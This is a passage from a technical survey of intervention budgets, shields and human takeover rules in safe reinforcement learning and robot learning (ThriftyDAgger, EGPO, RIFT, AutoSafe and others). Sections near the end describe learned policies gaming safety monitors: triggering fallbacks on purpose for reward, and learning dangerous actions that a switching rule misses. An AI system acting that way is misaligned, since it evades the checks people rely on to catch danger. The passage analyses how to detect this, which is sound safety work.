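Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, start with the budget and calculate the thresholds from it. Their robot learns a task by imitating a person, who takes over when the robot requests help:

1. The supervisor chooses α, the share of steps on which the robot may request help.
2. The program gives each state the robot has visited a novelty score and a risk score. Novelty is the disagreement among several policies trained on different samples of the person's actions. Risk is one minus the estimated discounted probability of completing the task.
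3. The program sets each threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of past scores. With α = 1% and 10,000 past states, this is roughly the 100th highest score.
4. The robot hands over control when either score exceeds its threshold.
5. The person hands it back when the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and its risk is below the median of past scores.

This rule sets a threshold on risk, not on how much a human takeover would reduce it, so it works best if the person is about equally capable in every state. That assumption is probably reasonable for the simple manipulation tasks in the study, but less so for a car that is already skidding.

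Because each trigger has its own 1% allowance, the total can exceed 1%. The robot requests help on 1% of steps if both triggers always select the same states, 1.99% if they are independent, and 2% if they never select the same state. In a simulated task, Hoque and colleagues measured 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk. They describe both as approximately within the 1% budget, but together the rates come to 1.94%, almost twice the budget. Giving each trigger 0.5% would keep the total within 1% on past data, but it would leave some of the allowance unused when the triggers overlap. A better method is to convert both scores to percentile ranks, take the higher rank in each state, and set a single threshold at the 99th percentile of the result.

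The budget also covers only the *start* of each intervention. In successful training episodes, the person took over 0.88 times on average and performed 43.6 actions, compared with 60.0 by the robot. The person was therefore in control for about 42% of the steps, despite a nominal budget of 1%. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where *C* is the number of handovers per episode, *L* is the time lost in each handover, and *I* is the number of actions per intervention. LazyDAgger, an earlier method in their comparison, needed 1.46 handovers and 13.2 human actions per episode. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if a handover costs more than about 52 steps. This could be true for someone interrupted in the middle of other work, but not for someone already watching the robot.

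The simulated task was to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Every method started with 30 demonstrations, and the interactive methods then trained for 10,000 steps:

| Method | Success alone | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Without the novelty trigger | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Without the risk trigger | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
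| Person decides when to take over | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

In a second experiment, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. ThriftyDAgger completed 9.2 tasks on average with 7.9 interventions, compared with 5.1 tasks and 10.0 interventions for LazyDAgger. A surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 trials alone and in all 15 with help. These are good results for choosing when to request help. But Hoque and colleagues used a 1% budget in both the simulated and cable tasks, so the results give little evidence on whether the method can meet other budgets.

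A quantile estimated from little data is also uncertain. With 1,000 past steps and a 1% budget, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. If the steps are independent, the future rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000 steps, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Conformal calibration can account for this sampling error, but a robot's consecutive steps are usually similar, so the true uncertainty is larger. The robot's policy also changes during training, so old scores may describe states the robot no longer visits.

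### Counting down a fixed number

When the limit applies to every single run, the switching threshold should depend on how many interventions and how much time are left. Suppose one intervention is left and each step's risk reduction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points. On the last step, the rule should use the intervention whatever the reduction, which prevents 5 points of risk on average. One step earlier, it should intervene only if the reduction exceeds the 5 points expected from waiting. With two steps still to come, the threshold is 6.25 points, and with ten it is about 8.6. The threshold plays the role of the Lagrange multiplier, but it falls as the end of the run approaches.

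Tan and colleagues trained an assistant to behave this way by including the number of remaining overrides in its state. When none remain, the user's action always stands, and the assistant loses reward for trying to override it. They compared this hard limit with a fixed penalty per override, a penalty that adapts to a target rate, and an earlier method that overrides only actions it considers much worse than the best one. They ran the tests in the games Lunar Lander and Super Mario Bros., with simulated players who made different kinds of mistakes. They trained ten assistants for each setting and tested each one over 100 episodes.

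The fixed penalty generally gave the best results, and reached a nearly optimal score in Super Mario with overrides on 21% of steps. The hard limit did about as well as the earlier method for three of the four Lunar Lander players, but extremely badly for the fourth, who often repeated the previous action and so took much longer to land. A number of overrides that is enough for a short episode may run out halfway through a long one, so designers should scale it to the expected length.

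The adaptive penalty had the opposite problem. Assistants with targets of 0%, 10% or 20% still intervened often. Tan and colleagues explain that the assistant will exceed the target whenever an override is worth more than the penalty. But with a target of 0%, every override raises the penalty and nothing lowers it, so the overrides should stop with enough training. The penalty had probably not risen far enough before training ended. Tan and colleagues describe a 10% target as a way for users to say they don't want to lose control more than 10% of the time, which is misleading if the assistant can exceed it.

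Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, also put the remaining budget in the state, but they remove any action that would use more than what is left. Doing nothing uses none of the budget, so it is always allowed and the controller can never exceed the budget. In their work, an intervention is any action by the controller, whether or not it overrides someone else. Some interventions, such as long-acting insulin, have lasting effects, and others work immediately.

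They tested budgets of 50, 100 and 200 interventions in 1,000-step episodes with a simulated running robot. Their method first decides whether to act and which type of action to use, and then how strongly. A simpler controller decided everything at once:

| Budget | Return with separate decisions | Return with one joint decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 34.3 | 19.1 |
| 200 | 196.5 | 29.4 |
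| Unlimited | 1,650 | 1,676 |

The joint controller used both types of action in every decision, so each decision used two units of the budget and it could act at only half as many steps. This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment had only five training runs per method, and no single difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More strikingly, both controllers lost much of their return under every limit, and even 200 interventions gave only about 12% of the unlimited return.

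In a simulation of one diabetes patient, the budget was 40 interventions over 288 steps. The controller that made the decisions separately kept blood glucose in the target range 90.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the joint controller. Two methods that enforced the budget with a penalty signal kept it in range only about 11% and 12% of the time, because they gave too little insulin. The penalty may not explain these poor results, since Mguni and colleagues point out that a controller from the same family of learning algorithms did almost as badly without a penalty signal.

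### When the risk changes

The designs behave differently when the environment becomes more dangerous. Suppose designers set a threshold so that 1% of steps exceed it. The weather then worsens, and 3% of the next 10,000 steps exceed it.

With a fixed threshold, the fallback intervenes 300 times, three times the budget. With a fixed rate, the program raises the threshold until only 100 steps exceed it. The other 200 steps go ahead, although the threshold used before the weather changed would have stopped them. If intervening at those steps would have reduced the risk of a violation by an average of 5 percentage points, meeting the budget leads to 10 extra violations.

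The opposite happens when the environment becomes safer. If only 0.2% of steps exceed the old threshold, a fixed threshold leads to 20 interventions. A fixed rate still leads to 100, including 80 that designers would previously have considered unnecessary. A quantile rule therefore uses the whole budget even when there is little left to prevent. Adding a minimum threshold avoids this.

A fixed rate can also hide the change from anyone monitoring the system, because the intervention rate stays near 1% however bad the weather gets and only the threshold moves. Operators should therefore monitor whichever of the two is not fixed. A sudden change could mean that the world has become more dangerous or only that the critic has become less accurate, so someone should investigate the cause.

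### When no rule can meet both limits

Designers can check whether a budget is compatible with a safety requirement by calculating the fewest violations possible at each intervention rate. In the driving example, 10 interventions leave 4.08 expected violations per 1,000 steps. Further interventions take place on ice, and each removes only 0.02. If the safety requirement is at most 4 violations, designers need 14 interventions, so a budget of 10 is too small. If the requirement is at most 3, no budget is large enough, because even intervening at every useful step leaves 3.88. Designers would then need a better fallback, a better learned policy, or fewer trips in icy weather.

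These cases call for different remedies, but a program that penalizes both violations and interventions behaves the same way in all of them. No switching rule can meet every limit, so the program keeps raising the penalty for a limit that is exceeded and never converges. A steadily rising penalty is therefore a warning that the limits may be incompatible.

*A Game of Pawns* (2023) describes how to find the smallest number of interventions with which a shield can guarantee safety on every run. The method models the shield as a player in a game who may take control at most *k* times, and finds the lowest *k* for which the shield has a winning strategy. Suppose a robot's route goes through three narrow doors, and its learned policy might hit the frame of any of them. If each door needs its own correction, the lowest *k* is 3, and a budget of 2 can't guarantee safety. If one early correction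 can send the robot down a corridor without doors, the lowest *k* is 1. This is the best way to set a hard budget when designers have a finite model of the system, but few real systems have one.

### After the budget runs out

The designs also differ in what happens to a dangerous action once the interventions are used up:

| Design | If more steps become risky | Once the budget is spent |
|---|---|---|
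| Fixed price or threshold | The intervention rate rises | The fallback keeps intervening |
| Quantile of recent scores | The threshold rises and more danger gets through | The fallback keeps intervening until an update raises the threshold |
| Remaining count in the state | The count runs out earlier | The dangerous action goes ahead |

Designers of a safety system should hold some interventions in reserve so that the agent doesn't keep running unprotected once the budget is spent. With a budget of 20, the rule might use 15 as usual and keep 5 for steps where the risk reduction exceeds 20 points. It should also save the last intervention for a fallback that brings the system to a resting state and keeps it there. A car, for example, would pull over after its nineteenth intervention.

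A cooldown is a minimum time between two interventions. A cooldown of 100 steps permits at most 100 interventions in 10,000 steps, so it enforces a 1% limit and also prevents a short burst of interventions from using the whole budget. It would be dangerous for emergency braking, because a second pedestrian may appear two seconds after the first. Cooldowns are suitable only for resource-intensive interventions that have a safe substitute requiring fewer resources.

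*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses cooldowns in this way for image classifiers whose input data change over time. Retraining costs 12 units and returning to an earlier version costs 1.5, and the controller must wait before repeating either. Handing uncertain cases to a fallback such as human review costs 0.3 and has no cooldown. The controller uses a limited number of labels to check a random sample of recent predictions, then calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds 20%, the controller hands cases over immediately and schedules a heavier repair for when the cooldown allows it.

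They compared this controller with a version that had no such bound, on three streams of images:

| Image stream | Violations without / with the bound | Cost without / with the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue scans from several hospitals | 7 / 0 | 18.7 / 24.6 |
| Drawings, paintings and photographs | 11 / 1 | 22.5 / 29.8 |
| Artificial changes to small images | 8 / 0 | 16.8 / 21.2 |

Almost all the violations disappeared, but cost rose by 26% to 32%. The label budget can still run out. If 10% of sampled predictions are wrong, a standard statistical bound needs about 150 labels to confirm with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 20%. The paper's bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, so it probably needs more. Without fresh labels, the controller can no longer confirm that the classifier is safe and has to keep handing cases over. That is the right way to fail, but it could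 soon overwhelm the reviewers.

The same idea can make the budget a soft target with a hard safety override. The rule always intervenes when the risk reduction exceeds a fixed threshold, and spends the rest of the budget on less serious cases. If 60 of the 300 risky steps in the bad weather exceed the threshold, the rule intervenes on all 60 and has 40 of its 100 interventions left for the next most useful steps. If 150 exceed it, the rule intervenes on all 150 and overruns the budget by 50. The overrun should trigger a change in how the system operates, such as a lower speed limit, because otherwise the budget has no effect. For most safety systems, this seems better than a strict limit on interventions.

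Designers can also make the threshold depend on how much of a *safety* budget is left. Tomashevskiy proposes a shield that subtracts the safety cost so far from the total allowed for the episode and sets the next step's threshold from the remainder. The simplest version divides the remainder equally among the remaining steps. With a budget of 10 units for 100 steps, the first threshold is 0.1. If the first 50 steps use 2 units, the threshold rises to 0.16. If they use 4.5, it rises to 0.11.

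The total cost stays within the budget as long as each step's cost stays within its threshold. Tomashevskiy therefore assumes that every state the system encounters has a fallback action whose cost is within the current threshold. This assumption fails in unrecoverable states, where protection matters most.

A threshold of this kind doesn't limit interventions. If the early steps use much of the safety budget, the threshold becomes stricter and the fallback acts more often, possibly when the intervention budget is also running low. Near the end of a safe run, the threshold can become too lenient. With 8 units left for the last 10 steps, it would allow 0.8 per step, eight times its original value. Designers should set a maximum for the threshold so that a long period of safe driving doesn't allow the car to drive recklessly for a few seconds.

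## Training the learned policy to need fewer interventions

A switching rule only determines when to use the interventions that a budget allows. The learned policy mostly determines how often danger arises, so better training is the most direct way to reduce interventions without missing more dangerous situations. But if interventions also protect the policy during training, it can come to depend on them.

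### How a learner comes to depend on the fallback

A learner that gets credit for what the fallback achieves can earn more reward by triggering the fallback on purpose, as with the load balancer. This is why the learner that Peng and colleagues trained without a limit on interventions headed for the edge of the road. In tests without the expert, it earned 38 points per episode, compared with 392 for the expert.

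The learner can also come to depend on the fallback without this incentive, because it gets no practice in the situations that the fallback prevents. This dependence will go unnoticed while the fallback works.

Designers therefore need to test the policy both with and without the fallback:

| Violations with the fallback | Violations without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | The learned policy is safe in the tested situations |
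| Few | Many | The policy depends on the fallback |
| Many | Many | The switching rule misses dangers, or the fallback cannot prevent them |
| Many | Few | The fallback itself causes violations |

Testing the learned policy with the fallback measures the system that people will use. Testing it without the fallback estimates the harm if the fallback fails, which matters even if the fallback is permanent. Both tests should also measure task success, because a policy can avoid violations by doing nothing, such as keeping a car parked. For dangerous tasks, the test without the fallback has to take place in a simulator.

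### Expert Guided Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues designed Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) to prevent this dependence. A guardian, consisting of an expert policy and a switching rule, watches the learner throughout training:

1. The learner proposes a steering and acceleration command.
2. The guardian calculates how likely the expert would be to choose that command. If the likelihood is below a threshold η, the expert drives for that step and the program records an intervention cost of 1.
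3. The program trains a critic to estimate future reward. On steps where the expert drove, it also raises the critic's value for the expert's command and lowers it for the commands the learner prefers.
4. A second critic estimates the discounted number of future interventions.
5. The program updates the learner to increase the first estimate minus λ times the second, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier.
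6. A feedback controller adjusts λ according to how far the number of interventions per episode is from the limit *C*.

In the experiments, *C* was 20 and an episode could last up to 1,500 steps, so the limit allowed interventions on about 1.3% of steps in a full-length episode. The multiplier has to be high enough that the learner does not gain from takeovers. If a step driven by the expert is worth one point more to the learner than a step it drives itself, the learner still gains from driving badly when the penalty is half a point per intervention.

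The usual step-by-step update of the penalty per intervention tends to make it oscillate. Suppose interventions exceed the limit by 40, then 20, then 0, and the program adds a tenth of the excess to the penalty each time. The penalty rises from 0 to 4, then to 6, and stays at 6 even though the learner now meets the limit exactly. The penalty keeps pushing interventions down, and starts to fall only once they are below the limit. By the time it is low enough, the learner may have become far too cautious, and the cycle starts again in the other direction.

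EGPO instead uses a PID controller, a standard device in thermostats and cruise control:

$$\lambda \leftarrow K_p\,\delta + K_i \sum \delta + K_d\,\Delta\delta$$

Here δ is the average number of interventions per episode minus *C*, the sum covers all training rounds so far, and Δδ is the change since the last round. The first term disappears as soon as the learner meets the limit. The second corrects an excess that persists, and the third reacts to interventions that are rising or falling quickly. Peng and colleagues set the three constants to 5, 0.01 and 0.1. The second term would need 500 rounds of constant excess to match the first, so the multiplier depends mainly on current behaviour. With the plain update, training became very unstable and the final success rate fell from 85% to 67%.

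They trained on 100 road layouts and tested on 50 others, with no guardian in the tests. Each method had five training runs. The safety cost below is roughly the number of crashes per episode:

| Method | Success rate | Safety cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 | 392 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 | 388 |
| Constrained learning without an expert (SAC-Lagrangian) | 65% | 2.21 | 334 |
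| Learning from 250,000 recorded expert steps (CQL) | 72% | 0.24 | 374 |
| Copying the same recorded steps (behaviour cloning) | 57% | 0.13 | 362 |

EGPO completed about as many routes as the expert, with less than half the safety cost. Behaviour cloning had fewer crashes than EGPO, partly because it averaged 15 km/h while EGPO averaged 28 km/h.

The guardian's interventions were highly informative. When Peng and colleagues set the driving reward to zero, the learner still completed 79% of its routes. They describe the interventions as its only source of supervision, although the expert's commands presumably still shaped the critic in step 3. Success fell to 57% when they replaced the guardian's test with a rule that intervened when the car came too close to other vehicles or the road's edge. Such a rule stops some dangerous actions but does not compare the learner's driving with the expert's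 at every step.

EGPO's success depends on an expert that can already do the task. With experts that succeeded 60% and 30% of the time, training was less safe and the learner earned less reward. A fallback that only brakes would be an even worse teacher, since copying it would not teach the learner to reach a destination.

Peng and colleagues also prove a bound on the discounted number of failures during training, which grows in proportion to the expert's failure rate. The bound is very loose, allowing 12 failures if the expert fails on 0.1% of steps, with γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and a set of acceptable commands of size 1. It also covers only the learner and guardian together, not the learner alone. The experiments are better evidence. In the small trial with a human supervisor, EGPO had a total safety cost of about 6 during training, compared with about 450 for the constrained method.

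Corrections from a human supervisor are less consistent than those from a trained expert policy. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, recorded people steering a robot that had to hang up a decorative knot. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their actions varied widely in the parts of the task that needed precision. A robot trained to imitate them throughout the task would also learn their clumsy movements.

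Zhao and colleagues' method, SiLRI, requires the learner's action to stay within κσ(*s*) of the average human action in state *s*, where σ(*s*) is the standard deviation of the human actions and κ is a constant. The more the human actions vary, the more the robot can rely on its own estimate of future reward instead of copying them. Each state has its own Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the robot exceeds this limit. Zhao and colleagues report that SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time of the best previous method. This saved 18 minutes, which is considerable when someone has to stand beside the robot throughout.

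### Changing the action before the shield has to act

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) studies robots whose fallback is a complete stop. These stops can make people nearby uncomfortable and strain the machinery, and the robot needs time to get moving again.

A fixed penalty for each intervention is one way to make interventions less frequent, but it proved hard to tune. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the learner avoided the shield so strongly that its performance collapsed. The right value presumably lies in between, but designers would have to search for it again in every new task.

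Thumm and colleagues instead correct the proposed action earlier. Each of the robot's actions lasts for several control steps. At every one of these steps, the shield checks whether the robot could move for one more step and still stop safely. An action can pass this check at first and fail it halfway through, which forces a sudden stop. Their additional check takes place before the action begins, and simulates the *whole* action followed by a stop. If that could lead to a collision, the program uses one of two methods to find another action:

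- **Proactive replacement** draws random actions and executes the first that passes the check.
- **Proactive projection** looks for a point close to where the robot wanted to go. It draws a line from the robot's current position to the intended one, finds the longest stretch free of possible collisions, and plans a movement to the end of that stretch. If the planned movement fails the check, the program tries points closer to the robot.

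If neither method finds a safe action, the robot takes a neutral action, such as not moving. The original shield stays on throughout, so the robot is no less safe if a proactive method fails to prevent a sudden stop.

Thumm and colleagues tested both proactive methods, replacement and projection, on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target near a moving person. With the shield alone, the fallback intervened on up to 7.5% of steps at the start of training and 2.5% after training. They report that each proactive method reduced this rate to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. Neither method added much computation on most steps, though replacement was sometimes slow when it could not find a safe action.

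In a second set of tests, a small robot navigated among obstacles. Projection again greatly reduced interventions, with slightly lower returns. Replacement was less effective because the random search often failed to find any safe action. The search probably failed because a robot moving fast among many obstacles has few safe actions left.

The tenfold reduction covers only the emergency stops. Every proactive correction also counts as an intervention under the definition used here, because it replaces the learned policy's action. Proactive checks cover a longer time horizon and use worst-case assumptions about how the person may move, so they can reject actions that would never have led to a stop. The total number of replaced actions could therefore have risen. Accepting more replaced actions is worthwhile if the budget is meant to avoid sudden braking, but not if each correction requires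 a person's attention.

Thumm and colleagues also tried constrained learning, with a cost for each emergency stop and a PID-controlled multiplier like EGPO's. On the robot arm, no setting they tried produced a policy that performed well with few stops. They attribute this to the complexity of the task. Another likely reason is that an emergency stop only ended the bad action, without demonstrating a better one as EGPO's guardian did at each intervention.

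### What a learner can infer from an intervention

An emergency stop signals that something was wrong, but not what the learner should have done. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study what a learner can infer from these stops alone, with no other reward.

Whether a learner can learn a task just by avoiding interventions depends on how many different policies avoid them. If the expert intervenes whenever the learner's action differs from the expert's own, only the expert's policy avoids every intervention, so a learner that avoids them all has learned the task. If the expert intervenes for only one bad action in one state, almost any policy can avoid intervention, including many useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues measure the informativeness of an intervention rule by the difference in true performance between the best and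 worst policies that have the fewest possible interventions. A small difference means that avoiding interventions is nearly enough to learn the task.

In one example, a rule stopped a simulated lunar lander when it descended too fast near the ground. A learner trained with RLIF, an earlier method that trains only to avoid interventions, learned to stay away from the ground. It therefore avoided interventions but never landed.

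Pronovost and colleagues add a second source of information, a starting policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, usually from imitating demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\,D(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

Here φ is the probability of an intervention, *D* measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the starting policy's, and ω is a small weight, often 0.001. The new policy departs from the starting policy where this prevents interventions and otherwise stays close to it. If the starting policy tries to land, the new one will therefore also try to land, but more slowly.

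The RIFT paper proves that the best policy under its objective needs no more interventions than the starting policy, though it may not perform the task better. The paper also proves that when several policies tie for the fewest possible interventions, no method of choosing among them is best for every task. In one test, RIFT started from a policy that had been trained only on interventions and succeeded about half the time. RIFT barely changed the success rate, because the starting policy added no information beyond what was already in the interventions.

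The timing of interventions matters because the learner has to work out which action caused the trouble. A person who takes a second to react may press the button when the robot has already moved on to something harmless, and the learner then connects the penalty with the wrong action. Pronovost and colleagues simulated delays of up to 64 steps, as well as missed interventions and false alarms. They tested the trained policies without any interventions:

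| Fault in the interventions | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Missing at 99% of the steps that call for one | 20% | 95% |
| False alarm in 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results for delays of 4 to 20 steps vary too much between training runs to show a steady decline, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. A 32-step delay lasts 3.2 seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, but only 0.64 seconds for one that acts fifty times a second, which is well within the range of human reaction times.

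RIFT also worked when interventions were almost always missing, because even rare penalties push the policy in the right direction on average. Frequent false alarms did more harm because each one ended the episode, so the learner rarely saw what came later. This suggests that someone training a robot with an emergency stop should let doubtful cases run a little longer if the robot can't do much damage in the meantime.

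The way the program records an emergency stop also affects what the learner does. If the program treats the stop as the end of the task, the learner loses all later rewards and may put avoiding interventions ahead of everything else. When Pronovost and colleagues did this with no penalty for interventions, the intervention rate still fell and the success rate collapsed. They solved this by ending the recording but still crediting the learner with the estimated value of the next state. SAILR deliberately gives no such credit in its penalised training problem, but its learner also earns reward for the task itself.

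All these experiments used simulated experts, most of which intervened according to a precise estimate of how much worse the learner's action was. Real people will probably be less consistent about when they intervene, so RIFT's near-perfect results with delays may not carry over.

### Blending the two policies

A hard switch between the two policies also makes learning harder. Every rejected proposal leads to the same executed action, so the program has no information about which way to change the proposal.

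*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* replaces the switch with a weighted average. Its method, AutoSafe, executes

$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-w)\,a_{\text{learned}} + w\,a_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad w = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}$$

Here *m* is the safety margin, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary, and *p* controls how late the fallback's weight *w* rises. At a margin of 0.5, the fallback's weight is 38% when *p* = 1 and 8% when *p* = 5. At a margin of 0.1, the weights are 85% and 60%. At the boundary, the fallback always has full control, as with a hard switch.

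With a weight of 40% on the fallback, changing the proposal by one unit still changes the executed action by 0.6 units, so the learner can find out which changes help. Blending also reduces random exploration near danger. At a weight of 50%, the executed action has a quarter of the variance of the proposed action. The program trains *p* along with the policy, so the system can learn how early to begin blending.

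The tests compared AutoSafe with a hard switch that used the same kind of fallback, and with ordinary learning without protection. Each result is the average of five training runs:

| Task | Return: unprotected / hard switch / AutoSafe | Violations: unprotected / hard switch / AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 479 / 385 / 478 | 74 / 0 / 0 |
| Blood-glucose control | −155 / −124 / −131 | 24 / 0 / 0 |
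| Quadrotor | 0.6 / 18 / 741 | 2,437 / 50 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 602 / 1,881 / 2,015 | 1,896 / 0.2 / 0 |

The quadrotor result is by far the strongest. On glucose control, the hard switch scored slightly higher, and the difference for the four-legged robot is small compared with the variation between runs.

In another experiment, the fallback steered the cart-pole towards the centre of its track, while the learner had to reach a target 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m from the centre. With a hard switch and a target 0.1 or 0.2 m away, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's errors grew rapidly. With blending, the fallback's weight continued to fall. A hard switch therefore seems to work well enough when the fallback and the task agree, and blending helps most when they conflict. In three runs on a real cart-pole controlled at 50 Hz, the fallback's weight also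 fell during training.

Blending the learned policy's actions with the fallback's makes an intervention budget harder to define. The fallback's weight is above zero at almost every step, so counting every altered action as an intervention would give a rate close to 100%. The average weight is a better measure, but an average of 5% could mean slight corrections at every step or a complete takeover at one step in twenty.

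Blending may also make the learned policy depend on the fallback. Suppose the best steering command in some state is 0.3, and the fallback commands 0 with a weight of 50%. The learned policy has to propose 0.6 to get 0.3. Training rewards this exaggeration because the program evaluates the executed action. If someone later removes the fallback, the car will steer twice as hard as it should. The reported returns and violations are for the blended policy, so they don't show how the learned policy would behave alone.

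### Has the policy become safe or found the gaps?

All these methods measure progress by a fall in interventions, which can happen because the policy has become safer or because it has moved to situations where the switching rule fails to detect danger. In an earlier example, a critic blocked 19 of 20 dangerous shortcuts, and the policy learned to take the twentieth. Penalising interventions adds to the incentive to exploit such gaps.

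The intervention rate can't distinguish the two. Suppose that before training, a policy proposes 100 dangerous actions in 10,000 steps and the rule stops 95 of them. After training, the number of interventions has fallen by 80%, and there are no false alarms:

| Policy | Dangerous actions | Stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| After training, if it became safer | 20 | 19 | 1 |
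| After training, if it found the gaps | 39 | 19 | 20 |

The policy in the last row proposes fewer than half as many dangerous actions as before, but four times as many get through.

A policy may need fewer interventions because it has become safer or because it has learned dangerous actions that the switching rule misses. To tell which, designers need to count violations without using the rule or its risk score, and check whether the rule missed a larger share of dangerous actions as training went on. Training a second policy without a penalty for interventions would show whether the penalty was responsible. The most direct test is to make the rule ignore a particular area, such as everything on the robot's left, and see whether the penalised policy goes there more often than the unpenalised one.

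Testing without the fallback is not enough to detect this problem, because a policy that fails alone may have been relying on interventions that worked perfectly, without finding any gaps.

Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence that a policy can actually become safer. Their simulator counted crashes independently of the guardian. As interventions fell during training, crashes with the guardian present stayed close to zero. A policy that had learned to exploit unsafe actions the guardian missed would have crashed more. The trained policy also drove well on new roads without the guardian. But the guardian compared every action with an expert's, which leaves few gaps to exploit, so the result is only weak evidence about less thorough rules.

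The shield that Thumm and colleagues used prevents all the collisions it covers, provided that its model is correct. The main concern is then that the learned policy may rely on the shield, and their robot-arm experiments can't rule this out because they compared only shielded policies. AutoSafe's record of zero violations likewise shows that the combined system was safe in those tasks, but it is weak evidence that the learned policy would be safe on its own.

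Pronovost and colleagues come closest to testing intervention rules with a deliberate gap. Some of their rules for the lander covered only its horizontal movement. Policies trained with RIFT learned to avoid these interventions, and the ones that failed crashed into the ground, which the rules didn't cover. A policy can therefore satisfy an incomplete rule and still be unsafe. The training may not have pushed the policies towards the gap, though, because the starting policies were imperfect and may already have crashed in the same way.

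An easy precaution is to keep a second switching rule out of training and use it only for testing. If the first rule's interventions fall by 80% and the second's by only 10%, the policy has probably learned to avoid triggering the first rule more than to avoid the danger. The two rules should use different sensors or models where possible, since the test would miss any gap they share.

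## Agents that decide for themselves when to ask for help

All the switching rules so far need someone to know what the dangers are. A shield needs a model with the unsafe states marked, and a safety critic needs examples of violations. In an unfamiliar environment there may be neither, and if the harm is irreversible, the agent can't collect examples by trial and error. The agent can't tell from what it has seen whether an untried action would be excellent or disastrous. The remaining option is for the agent to recognise that it doesn't know what to do and ask a person.

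### Learning from a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor, such as the human driver in a robotic car. At each step the agent sees its situation, described by *n* numbers, and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do and the agent does the same. Every action carries some risk of catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never observes the size of that risk.

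The chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of the chances at each step. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe in 99% of runs and the agent does so in 97%, the regret is 2 percentage points. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as runs get longer, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

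An answer is useful for later steps only if it also applies to similar situations. They therefore assume what they call local generalization:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, and πᵐ is the mentor's policy. Using the mentor's advice for *x′* in situation *x* changes the risk by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. With *L* = 1 and a distance of 0.01, this adds at most one percentage point of risk. Such a limit seems reasonable for two X-rays with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, but less so for computer commands, where deleting "photos-old" may be harmless and deleting "photos" a disaster. For the limit to hold there, those two commands would have to be far apart in the numbers that describe the situation.

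Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, *L* is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong step adds an average risk of 0.0025%, but there are about 450,000 wrong steps, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to roughly one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

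The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance". For many such classes, situations must also not cluster too tightly, because an opponent who always chose distances just beside the cut-off could cause mistakes indefinitely. The agent then works as follows:

1. It starts with a set of candidate policies that includes a close match for the mentor's, and gives them equal weight.
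2. At each step it asks with a small fixed probability, and reduces the weight of candidates that disagree with the answer.
3. Otherwise it picks a candidate at random according to the weights and notes which action that candidate recommends.
4. It looks through its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even that one is too far away, the agent asks and stores the answer. If not, it takes the recommended action.

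The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and the distance test limits how much risk each mistake can add. If *L* is 1 and the test allows a distance of 0.0001, 100 mistakes add at most about one percentage point of risk in total.

Plaut and colleagues prove these bounds for a choice between two actions, and extend them to more:

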